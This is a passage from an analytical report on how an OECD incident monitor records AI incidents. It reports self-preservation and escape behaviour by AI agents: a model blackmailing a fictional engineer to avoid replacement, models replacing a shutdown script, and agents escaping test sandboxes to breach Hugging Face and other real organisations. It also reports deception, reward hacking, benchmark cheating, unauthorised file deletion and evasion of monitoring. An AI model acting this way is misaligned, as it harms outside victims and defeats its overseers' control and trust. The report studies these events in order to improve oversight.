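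AIM lists the people affected as consumers in all three Workday entries, so a search for workers would miss one of the most prominent lawsuits about AI in employment. The same search would find the Eightfold case and another hiring bias dispute, recorded in the OECD's *AI Hiring Tools Lead to Discriminatory Outcomes in US Recruitment* (2026), because those entries list job applicants as workers. Job applicants are arguably neither consumers nor workers, and a separate option for them would probably make the labels more consistent.

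### Who finds out

Even a wrongful arrest can go unrecorded as an AI incident if the victim doesn't know AI was involved. According to the AI Incident Database, which draws on a Washington Post investigation, some of the people arrested didn't know that facial recognition had played a part. They could report only an ordinary case of mistaken identity, which would leave AIM with no news story about AI to find.

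Figures from São Paulo suggest how much disclosure can affect the number of known wrongful arrests. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026) reports that a network of 40,000 cameras had led to thousands of arrests, and that police released over 8% of those detained because of identification errors. Even with only 2,000 arrests, that would be at least 160 people in one city. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports just over a dozen known wrongful arrests linked to the technology across the whole United States in recent years. The two places use the technology differently, so their error rates may differ. But the American count includes only cases that became known, while São Paulo's figure covers everyone the police detained.

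Detecting hiring bias depends even more on someone collecting evidence. A regulator could collect it without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue. But the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has deleted its guidance on assessing whether hiring software disadvantages protected groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

False matches and rejected job applications happen every day, but discrimination enters the record through publicity. Mobley had been receiving job rejections for about eight years by May 2025, when a judge let other applicants join his case. The earliest of the three AIM entries is from the following week.

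## Dangerous behaviour seen only inside laboratories

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report, or system card. For one test in the report, Anthropic invented a company and gave the model access to its emails. The model could learn from them that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Digital Watch's *Anthropic flags serious risks in the latest Claude Opus 4 AI model* reports that in 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

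The engineer was fictional, so nobody could complain, sue or call a newspaper. The public learned of the behaviour because Anthropic published it.

### From the test to the monitor

Anthropic released the model and its system card on Thursday 22 May, and the press had reported the story by the next day. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, called the test "fictional and highly contrived", because Anthropic had left the model no real options except to accept its replacement or try blackmail. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) adds that the model tried less drastic measures first. It also reports that the outside group Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model the group had tested.

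That weekend another outside group, Palisade Research, posted a result about OpenAI's o3 model on X. Palisade had given several models maths problems and told them to accept a shutdown if one came. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, Palisade ran the test 100 times on each model. OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and codex-mini each replaced the shutdown script at least once and kept working on the problems, while the other models always complied.

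AIM combined the two findings in one entry, the OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown*, and labelled it a hazard, which is a reasonable use of the OECD's definition. But the summary mentions "blackmail threats against engineers" without saying that the engineer was fictional. AIM also listed workers as the people affected and included psychological and reputational harm among the harm types, which is roughly what a real engineer would have suffered. Anyone who searched for psychological harm to workers would therefore find this fictional case listed with real ones.

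The shutdown test also appears in a second entry, the OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), dated 25 May. That entry also covers an unrelated finding, a previously unknown flaw in the Linux operating system that o3 had discovered in tests by an independent researcher, Sean Heelan. AIM labelled this entry a hazard too, but listed businesses, governments and the general public as affected, and not workers. Together, the two entries cover three findings and count the shutdown test twice.

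Detection worked well for at least the shutdown test, which was in AIM within days of Palisade's post. But before AIM's software could pick it up, somebody had to publish the result and reporters had to find it interesting enough to cover.

### Why a staged test is weaker evidence

A staged test is not a near miss. The passengers on the airliner that narrowly cleared the mountain in 1974 could have died, but nobody could have been harmed in the blackmail test, whatever the model did. It was closer to a crash test, in which engineers arrange a collision to learn how a car behaves. The danger is what the same model might do elsewhere, so the result is best understood as evidence for a warning.

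How good that evidence is depends on how well the test resembles real use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collect the main criticisms of tests for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users want:

- a model may recognise that it is in a test and change its behaviour;
- the scenarios are often simplistic, and some encourage the model to act out the part of an evil AI;
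- many experiments produce striking anecdotes without testing a hypothesis;
- a test may show only that a model *can* scheme when prompted, and not that it tends to;
- no test shows how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The last two criticisms matter most for a monitor. The 84% is the blackmail rate in one scenario that Anthropic designed to force a choice, and a different scenario would have produced a different rate. Estimating how often a model would blackmail people in practice also requires knowing how often it would have a secret to use, a threat to its existence and no better option. That frequency is unknown and may be tiny.

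Google's research shows how much a model's behaviour in tests can depend on the set-up. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks that offered opportunities to misbehave, set in the code that Google's alignment researchers use. The models did not scheme unprompted. When the prompts encouraged them to pursue goals or gave them a hidden one, they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage. Both results are useful, but a headline that mentioned only the second would be badly misleading.

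By contrast, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes an event in real use, so nobody needs to argue about whether the scenario was realistic. In this AIM entry from July 2026, a model deleted people's files and entire databases without their consent. AIM labelled the event an incident, and the entry's summary mentions that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand.

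That warning illustrates why the weaker evidence is still worth recording. Laboratories can repeat a test under controlled conditions and fix a problem before it affects customers, and later incidents can show which warnings were right. The common reporting framework makes it harder than it should be to check warnings against later incidents, because none of its 29 fields links an incident to an earlier report of the same hazard.

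### One label for very different findings

AIM has continued to file laboratory findings as hazards, although its language models don't always classify them consistently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of deceptive behaviour in advanced models. AIM labelled its entry on the study, the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), a hazard, along with most of the articles in it. But it labelled several articles "Complementary Information" and one an incident, on the grounds that the tests had already demonstrated the deception. It labelled a TechCrunch article a hazard, but two apparent copies on other sites, with the same headline, "Complementary Information". The majority vote gave a sensible result this time, but a less widely reported study might have only two or three articles to count.

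Three entries from 2026 cover findings that Anthropic published about its own models, and AIM labelled all three hazards:

- The OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* describes high-pressure simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail, deception and cheating. Anthropic's researchers connected this with internal states that resemble emotions.
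- The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* concerns a standard test of web research, BrowseComp. The model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.
- The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* is mostly about a success. A group of agents did far better than human researchers on a problem in AI safety, but also found ways of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task measures success.

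Only the second is much like a near miss, because the model did something that the test was not designed to provoke. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds information. The first was a staged simulation, and the third was a research result with a worrying side effect. Someone who filtered AIM for hazards would get all three, along with forecasts of falling asset prices, and would have to read each summary to tell them apart.

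The harm types don't help much either. AIM listed "reputational" for the benchmark, "public interest" for the research agents and nothing for the simulations. AIM's language models evidently don't fill in this field consistently when no harm occurred.

All three findings, on blackmail, cheating in an exam and machines that outdo scientists, make obvious headlines. System cards also describe a lot of behaviour that would make a dull news story, and AIM is much less likely to record it.

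### METR's 44 cases

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, includes less newsworthy events in its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The list has 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. They were collected for METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February to March 2026 and for which several AI companies gave it access to their models. METR adds new cases as it finds them.

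| Where METR found the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own evaluations of models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the blackmail scenario would not qualify. It believes that most of the 24 cases from public documents happened during real use. Thirteen of them involve Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, so many of the users were probably Anthropic's own staff. These cases are therefore better evidence than a staged test, and much closer to the internal near misses that would be useful to a reporting system.

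The total of 44 does not measure how common such behaviour is. In its own evaluations, METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, but it included only those that looked most interesting after a quick review. It also warns that companies may have failed to notice or report far more severe incidents.

#### Looking for the Mythos events in AIM

A small sample of three events from the Mythos Preview system card gives some idea of how many such cases reach AIM. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights these events, which are probably among METR's 13. In one, the model escaped a restricted test environment and published details of how it had done so. In another, it posted internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. In the third, a user asked it to end one evaluation job and it ended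 others as well.

AIM has at least three entries about Mythos Preview from April 2026, all labelled hazards:

- the OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), which combines Anthropic's decision to limit access with an accidental leak of source code from another product;
- the OECD's *Anthropic's AI Model Claude Mythos Raises Security Concerns and Reveals Emotional Mechanisms* (2026), about the model's ability to find software flaws and the research on emotion-like states;
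- the OECD's *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), about the decision to limit access.

None of the sample's three events is the subject of any of these entries or appears in their summaries, though AIM may have recorded one of them elsewhere.

The information did reach AIM's articles. In the entry on restricted access, the explanation under a Hindi-language story mentions the model's "ability to break containment". But most of the other articles were about cyberattacks, share prices or the defensive consortium that had access to the model, so the entry's summary was about those topics too. A system card that describes 13 separate events usually leads to one big news story, and even a perfect classifier would turn that story into one entry.

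Human editors handled the first event differently. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page lists it as a separate incident, number 1613, dated 7 April 2026. According to the editors' description, the testers had instructed the model to get past the network restrictions and contact a researcher. It then posted the details publicly, which was unexpected. Press headlines about a model that "escapes" its test tend not to separate what the model was told to do from what it did unprompted.

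The editors took longer, however. Atherton reports that the database added incidents 1471 to 1618 between May and July 2026, so they probably added number 1613 near the end of that period, perhaps three months after the announcement. The database also relies on published reports, including press coverage of the test. Careful editors can separate events that AIM groups together, but they can't recover an event that a company left out of its system card.

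### Cases that users posted online

Besides newspapers and companies' logs, another source is the screenshots people post when an AI system does something alarming. Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, object that news-based monitors favour newsworthy events and can be months late in recording them. An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a folder rarely makes the news, but its user may well complain on social media.

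*Scheming in the wild* describes a search of X for such complaints between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The search covered posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model discarded most of the results, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, removed events from experiments and merged duplicates.

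| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The term "scheming-related" covers misbehaviour without concealment, such as an agent that kept archiving someone's emails after several commands to stop, as well as plain deception, such as an assistant that invented test results for a trading strategy. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse. In one of the worse cases, a coding agent deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' work.

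#### How solid the 698 are

The researchers checked the scoring by comparing the model's ratings of 52 posts with those of two experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their combined rating at 0.77. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model was better than a human expert, because a combined rating is steadier than one person's and so easier to match. The sample was also small, and the researchers chose the posts themselves.

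The choice of threshold matters more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. The study gives that score when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report has some credibility problem. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more posting on X doesn't explain the whole increase. But neither figure measures how much agents were used, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use, or more attention to well-documented cases, could account for some of the rise.

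The method also misses successful deception, whatever threshold is used, because users can post only about problems they notice. Because the posts come from customers, they mostly concern released products. The researchers found no case of deliberate underperformance in a test or of pretended good behaviour during training, since those can happen only where developers test and train models. Public transcripts can reveal many small failures that newspapers don't report, but they don't replace a developer's own records.

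#### What AIM did with the study

AIM recorded the whole study as one entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and labelled it an incident. One article in the entry is labelled a "hazard" because "no direct harm has been reported", although the study documents deleted files and databases. AIM listed the system's task as chatbots, though many of the cases involved coding agents.

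The same thing happened in August, when the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute also funds, reported over 300 cases for July, nearly twice as many as for June. AIM recorded the announcement as a single incident in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

So about a thousand reported cases became two entries, and the data loss caused by GPT-5.6 became one. These composite entries are far larger than those for the chatbot lawsuits, and they cover the kind of behaviour that the laboratory tests warned about. A researcher could not compare hazards found in testing with incidents in real use by counting AIM entries.

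### Publication without a duty to report

Someone might object that the present arrangement works well enough, and that companies may not need to be forced to disclose internal events if they do so voluntarily. Anthropic had its own reasons to publish the blackmail result, and journalists, METR and AIM all picked it up. Nearly half of METR's cases come from Anthropic's system cards.

Anthropic's explanation supports this view. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead there, told Goldman (2025) in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that the company wanted to press other laboratories to become safer. But the results immediately drew a backlash on social media, where some people said they made them distrust the model and the company. Goldman expected the backlash to make other companies less open.

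The other companies' record on safety reporting was already uneven. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety document until weeks later, and one governance expert called the document "meager". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Companies that decide which models need a report can also choose which events to include in the reports they publish.

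METR's sources suggest that the unevenness continued into 2026. Of the 24 cases it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. None came from Google, Meta or any other developer. METR included every case it found described in enough detail, so the difference probably has more to do with how much each company records and publishes than with how often its models misbehave. Google does publish research on such behaviour, but the Gemini study reports average results over many tasks, not what one agent did on a particular occasion.

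Even a relatively open company doesn't publish everything. According to the summary of the OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), Anthropic's coding assistant had flaws that let attackers steal passwords and source code for over five months, and Anthropic fixed them without telling the public. An outside researcher, Aonan Guan, found the flaws. They were weaknesses in a product, not misconduct by a model, but customers had good reason to want to know about them.

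Outsiders have also found agents on the web, outside the systems they were supposed to use. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who tracked down sites where such agents had gathered. It also reports concern that frontier laboratories disclose too little about major security incidents.

Voluntary publication therefore shows that disclosure is possible, but the gaps in the resulting record depend on each company's policy. It also gives developers a reason to disclose less. As long as AIM depends on what companies publish, the most forthcoming developer will tend to collect the most hazard entries, and a reader who counts entries by company may mistake its openness for danger.

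The two anonymous cases in METR's catalogue suggest that some companies will tell an evaluator what they won't report publicly under their own names. AIM has no equivalent channel, and if it opened one, the framework's mandatory submitter field would be an obstacle.

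## The containment failures of 2026

On 16 July 2026, the AI hosting company Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its agents were responsible and that it had been testing them at the time. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also reached outside systems during tests. These incidents had real victims, unlike Anthropic's blackmail scenario, which involved a fictional engineer.

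### How the events became public

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a weekend intrusion in which agents carried out many thousands of automated actions and gained access to some internal data and several credentials. The company had stopped the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines and reported it to law enforcement. The company didn't know which model the agents ran on, and referred to "the attacker" as if somebody had sent them. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which would have been hard to do without announcing the breach.

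OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach indirectly. In its technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about agents in OpenAI's research network. That activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach.

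The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped an isolated environment. They had then broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company responded by reviewing 141,006 of its test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases of unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April. Irregular, a contractor, supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

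The three cases involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on even after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.
- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

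Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, and news reports followed, including PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise it ran, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. The project's human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and it stresses that the agents did not escape, since it had deliberately given them internet access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East dates AISI's announcement to 4 August.

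Meta's case became public two days later, when the news site The Information reported it and Meta then confirmed it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). One of Meta's models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access.

In September, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) adds that the posts stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers reasonably inferred that employees had probably known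 about the posts, but the timing does not prove it.

On 9 September, Fortune (2026) described activity on several other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI then disclosed unexpected activity on sites belonging to the US securities regulator and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said its agents had accessed only public information there. Transluce, a research lab, had separately found a failed attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack a Department of Education website.

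### How long disclosure took

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3–5 days | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the breach | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8–10 days | OpenAI |
| Earlier escapes inside OpenAI's network | From late May | August | 2–3 months | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three cases | April to July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
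| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 4 August | 7–10 days | AISI |
| Meta's case | Not disclosed | 6 August | Unknown | The Information, then Meta |
| Posts on DseWiki | June or earlier | 4 September | At least 2 months | Outside researchers |

The three organizations published fairly quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI took one day after finding the link to Hugging Face, Anthropic took six days after finding its three cases, and AISI took a week after its alert. Most of Anthropic's delay came earlier, before anyone had noticed anything wrong. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, was surprised that the companies took so long to detect such activity and weren't monitoring their tests in real time.

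The earlier escapes at OpenAI were different because some of its staff had noticed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two warnings from the technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. A week later, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator-level control of it. The company blocked the route they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

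The technical report says leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that point, or how significant it was. Different people had each seen part of the problem. This limits any reporting system that relies on developers, because a company can't report an incident its staff haven't recognised.

Of the main cases, only Anthropic's and AISI's became public without a victim, a journalist or outside researchers reporting them first. OpenAI said it disclosed the Hugging Face case to help defenders understand what models could now do, but it could hardly have kept the case secret for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of its servers. Meta confirmed its case after a journalist had learned of it, and OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode after researchers had published it.

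Anthropic says it began the review that led to its disclosure because of OpenAI's announcement, which followed from Hugging Face noticing the breach. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as the two organisations that Anthropic reached, the cases from April might well still be unknown. Meta's might be too, since Irregular began its investigation after working with a customer on the problem.

### Twelve entries in the monitor

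AIM has at least twelve entries on these overlapping events, from 20 July to 8 October. The OECD blog post from December links to the one from 8 October, about agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. The other eleven are:

- the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), from 20 July, before OpenAI came forward;
- the OECD entry on OpenAI's announcement, from 21 July;
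- the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, which adds a second victim;
- the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*;
- the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot;
- the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*;
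- the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, about Irregular's tests;
- the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, about an inquiry by the state of Alabama;
- the OECD's *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings*, which combines OpenAI's agents with a warning from over 100 technology companies;
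- the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*;
- the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, which also covers Hugging Face.

| Subject of the entry | Label | Harm types | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified agent at Hugging Face | Incident | Economic or property; reputational | Goal-driven organisation; reasoning and planning |
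| OpenAI's announcement | Incident | Economic or property; reputational | Goal-driven organisation; reasoning and planning |
| Hugging Face and Modal customer | Incident | Economic or property; reputational | Other |
| OpenAI's investigations | Hazard | Economic or property; reputational | Goal-driven organisation |
| Four developers | Incident | Economic or property; reputational; public interest | Goal-driven organisation; reasoning and planning |
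| Congressional scrutiny | Hazard | Economic or property; reputational | Reasoning and planning |
| Irregular's tests | Incident | Human or fundamental rights | Goal-driven organisation |
| Alabama inquiry | Incident | Human or fundamental rights; economic or property; reputational | Goal-driven organisation; reasoning and planning |
| Colluding agents and industry warning | Incident | Economic or property; public interest | Event or anomaly detection; reasoning and planning |
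| Anthropic's three cases | Incident | Economic or property; reputational | Event or anomaly detection |
| German wiki | Incident | Reputational; economic or property | Goal-driven organisation |

Seven of the eleven mention the Hugging Face breach in their title or summary, and five mention Anthropic's models.

#### Why one breach has so many entries

The story developed for months, far beyond AIM's four-day window. An admission, a second victim, a state inquiry and demands from Congress for testimony each produced a new group of articles. Most of these groups retold the Hugging Face breach as background, so it appeared in many of their summaries. The merging step didn't combine the groups, probably because each summary had a different mix of companies and consequences.

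The first two entries are only a day apart, so the four-day window can't be the whole explanation. The 20 July summary is about an unidentified agent that attacked a company, and the 21 July one is about OpenAI's models escaping from a test. By then these were known to be the same event, but the new information about who was responsible had made the summaries less alike. AIM therefore created a second entry when it should have corrected the first.

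Some of the entries should be separate. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked different organisations, and the wiki episode was not part of the Hugging Face attack. A careful editor might have made one entry for Hugging Face, one or more for Irregular's tests and one for the wiki, and attached the political reaction to whichever event prompted it.

#### Labels and tasks

Both hazard labels contradict the summaries in their entries. The summary about OpenAI's investigations reports breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, but the explanation for the label says no direct harm has occurred yet. The summary also says no agents left OpenAI's network, which can't be true if they broke into Hugging Face. In the entry on Congress, the summary describes hacked companies, but the explanation concerns warnings about uncontrollable AI and says no harm has occurred.

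The task field is even less reliable. AIM gives "event/anomaly detection" as the only task of Anthropic's models. That describes software such as a fraud detector, but the models were trying to break into computers. The list has no option for software agents, so the most accurate choice was arguably "Other", which AIM chose for the Modal entry.

These differences make the events hard to retrieve. A search for "goal-driven organisation" would find seven of the eleven entries but miss the one devoted to Anthropic. All eleven have "digital security" as an industry, but so would many ordinary cyberattacks.

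None of the eleven entries is about AISI's test, the clearest near miss of the summer, in which an agent tried to do harm and a person stopped it. The closest is the entry on four developers. Its explanation mentions attempts to inject malicious software and some attacks that caused no damage, but AIM labelled it an incident because it also covers successful attacks. AISI's case may have an entry elsewhere, but these eleven do not record what stopped the agent.

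#### A cause that took weeks to establish

Early entries also recorded facts that later changed. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, so the date field in the first reports could not have been precise. The stated cause changed more than the date. The 20 July entry attributes the breach to the AI system's "malfunction or misuse", which was all anyone could say at the time.

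OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developers didn't want, to solve hard tasks. A regulator using the July record would probably have looked for a missing software patch. The later explanation also calls for changes in how OpenAI trains and supervises its models.

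### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure and AIM's twelve entries count very different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that the monitor missed almost everything.

Mills's unnamed sources described occasions on which a frontier model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included bypassing safeguards, escaping from test environments, setting up message boards, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. Some happened in real use and others in internal tests, including tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

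That definition is likely to produce large numbers, because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Mills cites Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of adversarial experiments. Anthropic had designed those tasks so that escaping was the only way to solve them. Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access to real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is about 350 times the second. The models and tests were different, but much of the gap must come from the fact that the first figure counts attempts to escape and the second counts actual unauthorised access.

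Even a single case can be counted in several ways. Anthropic counts its six runs as three incidents because four of them affected the same company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that all the disclosures after 30 July concerned the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Irregular has an interest in a low number, but it has a point, because several customers' models attacked the same real website after Irregular gave a fictional company a name that turned out to be in use. This could count as one incident, because there was one mistake and one victim, or as several, because several developers' models were involved. AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, but warns that they were not separate incidents because most came from one agent's sustained activity.

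A capture rate is the share of all relevant events that reach a record:

capture rate = relevant events recorded ÷ relevant events that occurred.

Dividing the twelve entries by the number of episodes would give a meaningless rate (0.06% for 20,000 episodes, say) because entries are groups of news articles and episodes are individual acts by models. At least seven of the entries mention the same breach, and many of the episodes would not be incidents or even hazards under the OECD's definitions. For example, an agent that fails to escape from a test designed to elicit escape attempts may have put nobody at risk. The investigations were also unfinished, and Mills's sources expected the total to grow.

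#### What the companies reported later

OpenAI has since given a figure closer to what AIM is designed to record. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). These organisations are at least possible victims, and AIM's entries often concern victims. But a notice doesn't necessarily mean that agents hacked anyone, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information the agents reached was meant to be public.

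Nobody has a final count because the review is so large. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, using roughly 7,000 advanced chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems flag possible cases for human investigators to examine. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the work could take months, and that OpenAI still considers Hugging Face the most severe case it has found.

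Some confirmed cases were minor but reported late. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching public spending on medicines. The Australian authorities heard about it only in September. If OpenAI published a list of such cases with dates, victims and outcomes, researchers could check each one against AIM and calculate AIM's capture rate for one developer.

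### Did the monitor work?

In one sense, AIM worked well. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July, and AIM's first entry is dated the same day. AIM correctly classified the breach as an incident before anyone had publicly identified the developer. Its second entry is dated the day OpenAI identified itself as the developer. A policymaker who checked AIM that week would have learned about the most serious containment failure of the year, and could have followed the later disclosures, including the repetitions, through the autumn.

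AIM could not record any of these cases until a victim, a developer, a journalist or a group of independent researchers had made them public. Anthropic's earliest case was not public for at least three months, and better language models would not have helped AIM find it during that time. This is not a fault in the software, since the OECD built AIM to collect news, but it means that a quiet month in AIM is not evidence that nothing happened.

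OpenAI's internal warnings are the strongest evidence that recording only disclosed events is not enough. Its team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In 1974, almost exactly the same interval separated the airliner that narrowly cleared the mountain from the one that hit it. When OpenAI found in July that agents had exploited a flaw in a supplier's software, it told the supplier within a day, as security teams customarily do. No similar custom existed for telling other AI developers that agents were working around their restrictions.

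An early report might not have protected Hugging Face, since OpenAI already had the information and didn't act on it effectively, but it could have helped others much more. Anthropic found its three cases in a day once it knew what to look for, so a warning in late May would probably have uncovered the one from April and might have prevented later ones. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, similarly argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

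But hearing about a failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The unauthorised activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch them as they worked. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

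## Whether laws and the G7 questionnaire use the OECD's fields

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Commission's AI Office and also announced it publicly. A legal duty to report could fix AIM's biggest weakness with internal events, because a regulator can require reports of events that no journalist has discovered. The OECD would benefit only if the reports contained the information needed for its 29 fields and somebody passed them on.

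### What the EU counts as a serious incident

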